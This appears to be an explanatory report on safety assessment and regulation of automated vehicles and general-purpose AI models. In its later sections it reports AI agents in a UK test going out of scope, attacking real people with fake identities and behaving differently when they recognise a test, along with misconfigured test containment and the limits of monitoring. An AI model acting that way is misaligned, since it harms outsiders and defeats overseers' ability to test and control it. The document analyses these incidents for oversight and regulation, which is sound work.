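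Under any regime, an official needs declared limits on where and how the system will work, each with a working check, as in the truck's operating domain. A limit such as "no operation when visibility is below 100 m" can support a restriction if the system measures visibility, but "suitable weather" can't.

Every important estimate needs a stated uncertainty. An authority might tolerate one injury crash per million miles. Suppose one developer reports a rate of 0.5, based on 2 crashes in 4 million miles, and another reports 0.6, based on 60 crashes in 100 million miles. The second has shown that it meets the limit, because its 95% range runs from 0.46 to 0.77. The first has not, despite its lower estimate, because its range runs from 0.06 to 1.8.

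The official also needs **access to the raw data**, including excluded tests, near misses and the software version for each result. Someone other than the developer must be able to interpret this data. Sidley notes that under the draft UN template, vehicles must store safety data that authorities can retrieve in standard formats, and manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret it. An authority should test this before approval by requesting the record of one ordinary journey and reconstructing what the vehicle did.

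**Comparable measures** let an authority judge one developer against another. The authority can let developers choose their own metrics, as the UN rules do for coverage, and still require a few common ones. European Commission researchers tested candidate measures on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a measure based on following distance would pick out the crash about 88% of the time. Any developer could calculate this measure in the same way, though the result doesn't show that it predicts crashes for automated vehicles.

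Finally, the permit should set conditions that trigger action, with the numbers agreed in advance. Suppose a fleet is expected to have 16 injury crashes in the next 24 million miles, based on its previous record, and the authority will open a review if there are 25 or more. If the fleet is as safe as before, chance alone would trigger a review about 2% of the time. If an update has doubled the crash rate, the chance of a review is about 91%. A lower threshold would catch more bad updates but cause more false alarms. The permit should also specify what happens after a trigger, such as a return to the previous software within two days, so that officials don't have to negotiate it while the cars are still on the road.

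## Keeping the assessment valid after release

A permit that requires a review after 25 injury crashes works only if somebody counts the crashes. Developers also need to keep collecting evidence after release because approval tests can miss rare hazards. If a hazard arises once in 10 million miles on average, a million miles of testing has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Waymo's fleet drove 4 million miles a week in March 2026, and at that rate it would encounter the hazard about every two and a half weeks.

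A machine's surroundings also change. The warehouse owner moves racks, hires new pickers and takes on busier customers, so a description that was accurate in spring may be wrong by autumn. Software updates can change the machine's behaviour overnight.

### One indicator for the truck

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, chosen to show whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer investigates, corrects the problem and reassesses every claim that depended on the old figure. Total mileage and passenger ratings don't serve this purpose, because both can be high even when a claim is false.

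Claim B in the truck's safety case was that someone steps into its path without noticing it about 20 times a year, or five times a quarter. The truck can save its scanner data and video whenever it brakes for a person, and an engineer can then check whether the person had noticed the truck. The developer might set the threshold at ten events in a quarter where the person had not.

If the claim is true, chance alone will produce ten or more events in about 3% of quarters, so the chance of a false alarm is roughly 12% each year. If the true rate has doubled, the indicator has a 54% chance of reaching the threshold of ten in the first quarter and a 79% chance within two. A threshold of eight would catch a doubling in the first quarter 78% of the time, but would cause a false alarm in about 44% of years.

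On the day of the tenth event, the owner cuts the truck's top speed from 1.2 to 0.6 m/s, and an engineer reviews the recordings within a week. If the review finds, for example, that eight of the ten events happened beside a new rack that hides a corner, the owner moves the rack. The lower speed stays in force until the count falls. If the count stays at 40 a year, the developer can no longer claim one strike in 50 years on the old evidence. To make that claim, it would need to show that the truck fails to stop in at most one encounter in 2,000, which takes 6,000 independent staged approaches without a failure.

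This indicator is incomplete because the truck can't log a person it failed to detect. Somebody should therefore compare its log with a random sample of video from the hall's cameras, and ask the pickers about close calls. A quarter with no logged events may mean that the logger is broken.

The organisation also needs indicators of its own performance. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* separates measurements of the automated driving system from measurements of whether the safety management system remains effective. For the warehouse, a measurement of the second kind might be how many hours staff take to update the truck's map after moving a rack.

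### What UN rules make manufacturers report

Under UN Regulation No. 185, manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles in use and report certain events to the authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a draft guide that explains the regulation's duties without adding new ones and includes reporting templates and thresholds.

Some of the events are fairly easy to recognise. The draft examples on non-compliance include repeated departures from the driving requirements. Those on system failures, communications and maintenance include a loss of backup capability, an interrupted link to remote staff, and repairs that don't follow the manufacturer's instructions.

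It is harder to decide when poor performance amounts to an "unreasonable risk to safety", and experts argued over this in 2026. In May, SAE, the engineering body that defined the automation levels, proposed that it should only if an analysis of frequency and severity shows that the risk is unreasonable within the declared operating domain. Under this wording, given in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the warning signs listed in the guide are only examples to consider.

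A later proposal, listed on GlobalAutoRegs under the same title, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also cover performance "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation", apparently even without proof that the risk is unreasonable. But it would delete two of the warning signs, a reduction in safety margins and exposure to hazards above a set threshold.

Suppose an update makes a robotaxi stop 1 m from pedestrians instead of 2 m, and nobody has been hit. If a guide listed reduced safety margins, the authority would have good reason to expect a report. Under SAE's wording, the manufacturer could first spend months working out whether the change matters.

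SAE has a point that every system has limits, and an authority that receives a report about every small deviation may overlook the serious ones. But a manufacturer can't estimate the frequency of dangerous events early on. After one such event in a million miles, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. With a range that wide, a manufacturer could defend almost any conclusion. It would be better to require a report whenever an indicator crosses the threshold in the manufacturer's own safety case, and to let the analysis follow. The guide is still a draft, so its wording could change.

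### The American order on crash reports

American companies already report crashes under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Crash of an automated vehicle | Deadline |
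|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

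Companies have to report fewer kinds of crash for level 2 driver-assistance systems. They no longer have to report a crash solely because the vehicle was towed, a change that Consumer Reports criticised in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year from 67 developers and operators of automated vehicles. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it rejected requests to add mileage and near misses to the reports. It considers its reporting order an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That limits paperwork, but the reports alone can't be used to tell whether a fleet has more crashes because it is more dangerous or because it drives more. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent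 regulation, which would give it another chance to decide whether to require this data.

An incident must also involve a physical impact to be reportable under the order. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus while a child is crossing but touches nobody, the order doesn't require a report. NHTSA's first investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses followed a video from Atlanta, according to TechCrunch's account in Bot Mutiny.

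### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Reporting rules also depend on companies giving complete accounts of incidents. In a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes, and published their reports in January 2024.

Exponent found that the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so the car set off again with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. One camera still captured her legs, but the software wasn't tracking her. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

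Pulling over is sensible after many crashes, so this was a functional insufficiency in a safety response. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur only once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in the roughly 5 million miles its driverless cars had covered was between about 5% and 39%.

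The day after the crash, Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. The staff planned to play the video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but internet problems probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. The department learned about the rest from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October.

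Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude at Cruise. It did not find that the company's leaders or staff had set out to deceive regulators, but the effect on officials was much the same as that of deliberate concealment.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors for a false report. These payments were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions, and losing its permits did far more damage. Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

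An authority can guard against a repeat by requiring the company to submit the original recording with its first report. The recording would have to run from 30 seconds before the first impact until the vehicle's final stop, so that the company doesn't choose where it ends.

### The school bus recall

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These caused no known problem around school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, concluded that they were in its way and drove past it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this timeline:

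| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the rollout of the new release takes place |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's own monitoring picks up |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

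Waymo found the hazard through monitoring before anyone was hurt, and traced it to a particular change. But eight weeks passed between the first known event and when the last car was updated, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. Going back to the earlier release might have been quicker, although the cars would have lost any safety improvements in the new one.

The fix did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Austin ISD, the city's school district, recorded five violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that can't explain two later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a remote agent wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further incident on 25 March.

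The January incident suggests that the cars could wrongly pass a stopped school bus for at least two different reasons. Waymo may have removed the August fault completely, but keeping children safe around school buses required fixing both problems. The indicator should therefore count every time a car passes a stopped school bus, whatever the cause, along with the number of stopped buses the cars meet.

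Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* also concludes that the recall didn't fully address the problem. Waymo has since worked with the district to test how its cars respond to the buses' lights, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Despite that headline, the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Waymo reports no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it.

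### Which updates need a new assessment?

Repeating the whole assessment for every update would delay urgent fixes, while skipping it would leave the safety case describing an older machine. The developer can start by asking which claims a change could make false:

| Change to the truck | What it could affect | Work before release |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on a separate status screen | No safety claim | Record the change |
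| Retrained camera network | How closely the truck passes people, but not its emergency braking | Repeat the network's tests and drive ordinary routes |
| New braking software | Claim C, that the truck nearly always stops | Repeat the staged approaches |
| Top speed raised from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s | Claims C and D, and the permit | Redo the stopping calculations and seek a new permit |

The last change would fail at once, because at that speed the truck can't stop in time on a wet floor.

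Under European machinery law, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the affected machine again. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after sale, that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change counts only if it also requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

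If the warehouse owner hired a programmer to raise the truck's speed, and the truck then needed another scanner wired into its safety controller, the owner would legally become the manufacturer. If the extra danger called only for a warning sign, the change would not be substantial. Finding out which category applies requires a risk assessment, so an owner who doesn't look for new hazards may wrongly conclude that there are none. The definition also excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. Officials should check that "planned" means a specific change with tests, not just a sentence in the technical file about future improvements.

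The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles planned changes in more detail. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

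Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding on brain scans, and plans to retrain it for new makes of scanner. The plan might require each version to find at least 95% of bleeds and to do no worse than the previous version on any make. It should also provide new test scans for each version. Only versions that pass can go to hospitals without another application. Using the software for a new medical purpose would need a fresh application.

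A driving regulator could copy this for routine retraining, but Waymo's August release shows where such a plan might fail. The release changed the cars' predictions, but the danger came from existing features. Tests of prediction accuracy alone could have shown an improvement. A plan for vehicles therefore needs tests of the whole car in situations such as stopped school buses, even when the developer believes an update is unrelated to them.

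### Staged release

Developers can limit the harm from flaws they missed by releasing a system in stages, starting with a few vehicles or easy conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a new version has a flaw that injures one person per million miles on average. Releasing it to every car at once would injure about four people in the first week. Releasing it to 1% of the cars would reduce the distance driven with the flaw to 40,000 miles and the expected number of injuries to 0.04.

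The small first stage reduces both the harm and the evidence. At that mileage, the first injury would occur after 25 weeks on average. Few developers would hold back an update for that long, so they need a warning sign that is more common than injuries. If the flaw causes 100 illegal manoeuvres for every injury, the first stage will produce about four in a week, with a 98% chance of at least one. A flaw that produces no such warning sign will probably reach the whole fleet.

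Tightening a limit should take less evidence than loosening one. A developer might need several million miles without a serious injury before its cars can drive at night, but one bad incident can justify stopping night driving until engineers understand what happened. Waymo tightened its limits quickly after finding a problem with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, it began using weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which its cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, while the permanent fix was still in development (Waymo, 2026).

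Critics object that staged release is an experiment on people who never agreed to it, such as a child getting off a bus. Supporters reply that some hazards appear only in real use, so a ban on learning from real use would keep out machines that could eventually save many lives. Human drivers are dangerous too. Austin's school district recorded thousands of illegal passes of school buses in the 2025–26 school year, and officials told a local broadcaster that people were driving in the vast majority of cases.

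That comparison would be fairer if made per bus encounter, since human drivers far outnumber robotaxis. Even a favourable result wouldn't fully answer the objection, which is partly about who can stop the experiment. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, including from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. Waymo refused, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Texas law bars local authorities from regulating automated vehicles, so the district couldn't impose the limit itself.

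The remote agent's mistake in January happened at 7:55 a.m., during the hours when the district had asked for a halt. A temporary halt would have prevented it, though the company would have lost some fares and human drivers, who also pass school buses, might have made some extra trips. Staged release is easier to defend when the developer has strong evidence before the first stage and a public authority can tighten the limits without the company's consent. In Austin, the company benefited from continuing to operate and also decided whether its own fix was good enough.

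## Assessing software agents and general-purpose models

The same steps apply to software. Suppose the warehouse owner uses a software agent to keep the trucks running. The agent reads suppliers' emails, orders spare parts and edits the schedule that sends trucks and pickers to their aisles. It runs on a general-purpose model. The model's developer did not train it for any single task, and millions of other people use it for their own purposes.

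The owner can still declare an operating domain, but it consists mostly of permissions. The agent may spend up to £500 per order, email ten approved suppliers and edit the schedule, but it may do nothing else. Each limit needs a check outside the model, such as a payment system that refuses an order for £501. A written instruction not to overspend isn't a check, because the model might not follow it.

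The hazard analysis also works much as it did for the truck. An order that sends a truck into an aisle where a picker is crouching is dangerous whether the agent made a mistake or obeyed instructions that someone hid in a supplier's email, so the scheduling software should reject it.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) offers a quick way to decide how much checking such an agent needs. It grades the agent's autonomy from 0 (the agent only assists) to 3 (nobody checks its output), and the impact of a mistake from low to high. An agent that edits the truck schedule unsupervised has level 3 autonomy, and its mistakes have a high impact, so it needs thorough validation and a fallback. The two grades leave out how often mistakes happen, so they can't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

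Assessing risk is harder for the model's developer than for the warehouse owner. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risk of a general model without a defined operating domain, because the model has too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes defining a domain for each type of use. That helps the warehouse owner, but the developer releases the model before knowing what most customers will do with it.

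Some of those customers will want to cause harm, so the developer has to account for someone who wants help with a weapon as well as careless shortcuts.

There is also no human benchmark for the worst outcomes. The owner could compare the agent's ordering mistakes with a clerk's, but there is no acceptable rate at which a "careful and competent" person causes mass casualties. Accident records don't help either, because by the rule of three, showing that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years of use without one.

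### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models, or frontier models, have mostly responded by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new justification. One might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests the model against each threshold and, if the model falls short, argues that it can't do that kind of harm. If it reaches the threshold, the argument has to rest on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

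Some developers then publish their reasoning. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, covers biological and chemical weapons, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Unlike an acceptance criterion, a threshold measures ability rather than risk. Two equally able models can pose very different risks if one has ten times as many users or weaker filters. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists updates to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can tighten or loosen a threshold, so officials should ask for the old and new wordings and the test results under each.

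Tests of ability can also be too easy. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

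The developer has to show that its safeguards work and that they are switched on. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 95% of traffic. If 10,000 dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic, 500 never reach the filter and it misses another 95, so 595 get through. Someone who had tested only the filter would have expected 100.

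### A chain from misuse to deaths

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had to estimate the risk of disasters that had never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they split an accident into steps, estimated how likely each step was and multiplied the probabilities. Where there were no records, experts supplied ranges. Anna Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method to AI in 2025. They ask assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Irigoyen and colleagues describe related work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who used a fault tree to sort the ways AI could harm whole societies.

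Suppose criminals use a general-purpose model to attack hospitals' computer systems. In this invented example, the experts think each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year that seek the model's help | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Share that get past the developer's safeguards | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one | 0.03% | 1% | 30% |
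| Deaths per successful attack | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Multiplying the middle values gives one extra death a year (100 × 10% × 1% × 10). The low values give 0.004 deaths a year and the high ones give 240, but both extremes are unlikely because the experts would have to be wrong in the same direction about everything. If their errors are independent and each estimate has the log-normal shape used earlier for takeover times, the 90% range is from about one death every 40 years to nearly 40 a year.

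Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the third step. If researchers knew the other three values exactly, the range would still run from 0.03 to 30 deaths a year. If they instead narrowed only the third step, to between 0.3% and 3%, the range would shrink to between 0.2 and 5. A developer who spent a year improving its count of attempts would therefore learn almost nothing more about the risk.

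An official who receives a single figure should ask whether it is the middle of the range or the average. In this example the average is about eight deaths a year, because the few worst possibilities raise it so much. Broad categories can also hide a wide range. In Khlaaf's example of a language model that produces biased text, the likelihood category "occasional" runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

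Developers can study the third step with an uplift trial. They give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does on a harmless substitute for the real task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites "concerning results" in biological uplift trials as a reason for the company's strong filters.

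Small trials provide little evidence about whether a model helps attackers. If 6 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 2 of 40 without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Volunteers may also differ from criminals, who can be more skilled and can spend months on an attack.

The chain is still useful because it shows a regulator which estimate to challenge. The final number is much less trustworthy, because if the experts have left out a way of causing harm, none of the ranges accounts for it.

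### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's report presents its argument about misalignment in a form close to a safety case, with eight main claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, hidden misalignment running through everything a model does is "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic claims to be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument about this kind of misalignment therefore depends heavily on it being rare or on the model being too weak to act on it.

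Anthropic called the risk very low in February and later concluded that it was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of the later conclusion in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think that Anthropic's safeguards or its training had made the risk low.

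They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This agreement is less useful to a regulator than it may seem. A truck that is safe because it has good brakes will probably still be safe next year, but the argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage may fail with the next model. A permit based on that argument should expire when the developer trains a more capable model.

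The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but the reviewers thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two groups of experts with much of the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold meant to trigger action.

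Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is a legitimate commercial reason, but it doesn't apply to a regulator bound by confidentiality, which should have the full version.

Outside review has also improved at least one of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

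### An attack during a British test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise: retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to find out the most the models could do.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

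The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended every run within an hour. The exercise itself had no live monitoring. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders. In some runs, a configuration mistake made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

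The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of scope. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%. At a rate of 21%, a tester who ran the exercise three times would have about an even chance of seeing no run go out of scope.

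AISI replayed the scenario and published a follow-up in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unconnected person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. A developer therefore can't treat a model's good answers about right and wrong as evidence of how it will act during a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

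Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks that it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 96%, they will measure 0.2% and may conclude that it is five times safer, even though it behaves the same in real use. METR (2026) raised this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests in March, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation.

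Testers can reduce the problem by replaying tasks from real use, and by checking whether behaviour changes when they make a test more or less obvious. They also need to contain the tests, which can make them less realistic, because a model can more easily recognise a sealed network as artificial. The institute now intends to justify internet access case by case, control connections more finely and monitor each run live. It also advises other testers to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task.

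Testers should also check the containment directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given them one. A script that tries to open an outside web page before each run would have detected the connection.

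Finding such incidents afterwards is harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four known incidents. After finding the fourth, the company scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The larger scan picked up all four known incidents, but a method that misses half of all such incidents would still catch those four about one time in 16.

### Duties in law

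The law on general-purpose models is newer than the law on vehicles and leaves more to developers:

| Law or proposal | Main duties | Who assesses the risk first |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer |
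| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | The developer |
| Bills in the US Congress | Government evaluations, and power to block dangerous models | Varies |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties on developers of such models are separate from the Act's rules on high-risk products and have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

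California's law works similarly. It applies its strictest duties to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow that framework. A vague framework therefore contains fewer commitments that the state can enforce.

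The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An attack like the one in the British test probably wouldn't count, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived outsiders.

No federal law covers these risks yet. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as type approval does for cars. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

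Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz considers it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

### Should regulators watch in real time?

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators have been relying on knowledge that nobody has. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. A firm that adapts the model for a particular industry may understand it less well than the developer. The final user knows the job but may never hear about weaknesses that the others have kept confidential. And some risks arise only when the parts work together.

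In the warehouse, the owner would be responsible for an agent whose failures only the developer could have predicted. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but extend regulation to the rest of the supply chain. Microsoft funded the research, though this proposal would put more duties on suppliers like Microsoft.

They also think that reviewing firms' conduct after the event no longer controls the risk, and want regulators to take a more active role. One reason is that an agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions in an hour, so a quarterly audit comes far too late to stop it. Another is that many firms share a model, and no single firm's assessment would show how many others have the same flaw.

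Live monitoring has practical limits, however. Suppose a developer's customers run a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that flags 95% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,010 alerts a day, fewer than one in 100 of them genuine. At ten minutes per alert, checking them would take 21 people working eight-hour days. A large developer could employ that many, but a regulator checking alerts from ten such developers would need more than 200 reviewers. Monitoring also comes too late for irreversible harm, such as the release of instructions for a weapon.

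The company would therefore do most of the monitoring, which raises the worry that firms will write their own rules. The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, objects that Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. He also objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework doesn't bind its internal use of models. Amodei defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility, and argues that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry.

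In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton, who was about to join METR, wants minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks and independent checks of compliance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that such checks are possible across several companies. It describes a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which all four took part. METR (2026) favours repeating company-wide assessments over checking only at each release, which makes sense because developers use powerful models internally before the public can.

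Reed and colleagues are right that no assessment before release can predict everything an agent will do. That is a reason to add live oversight, but not to let companies decide what counts as safe. Flexibility matters much more in the design of a monitor, which may have to change every few weeks, than in the standard the monitor has to meet.

A regulator could, for example, require a company to stop at least 95% of staged attacks within a minute, and let the company choose how. An independent team would stage the attacks without warning and keep the details secret. If the company stopped 59 varied attacks in a row, the regulator could be 95% confident that the company met the standard for attacks of that kind.
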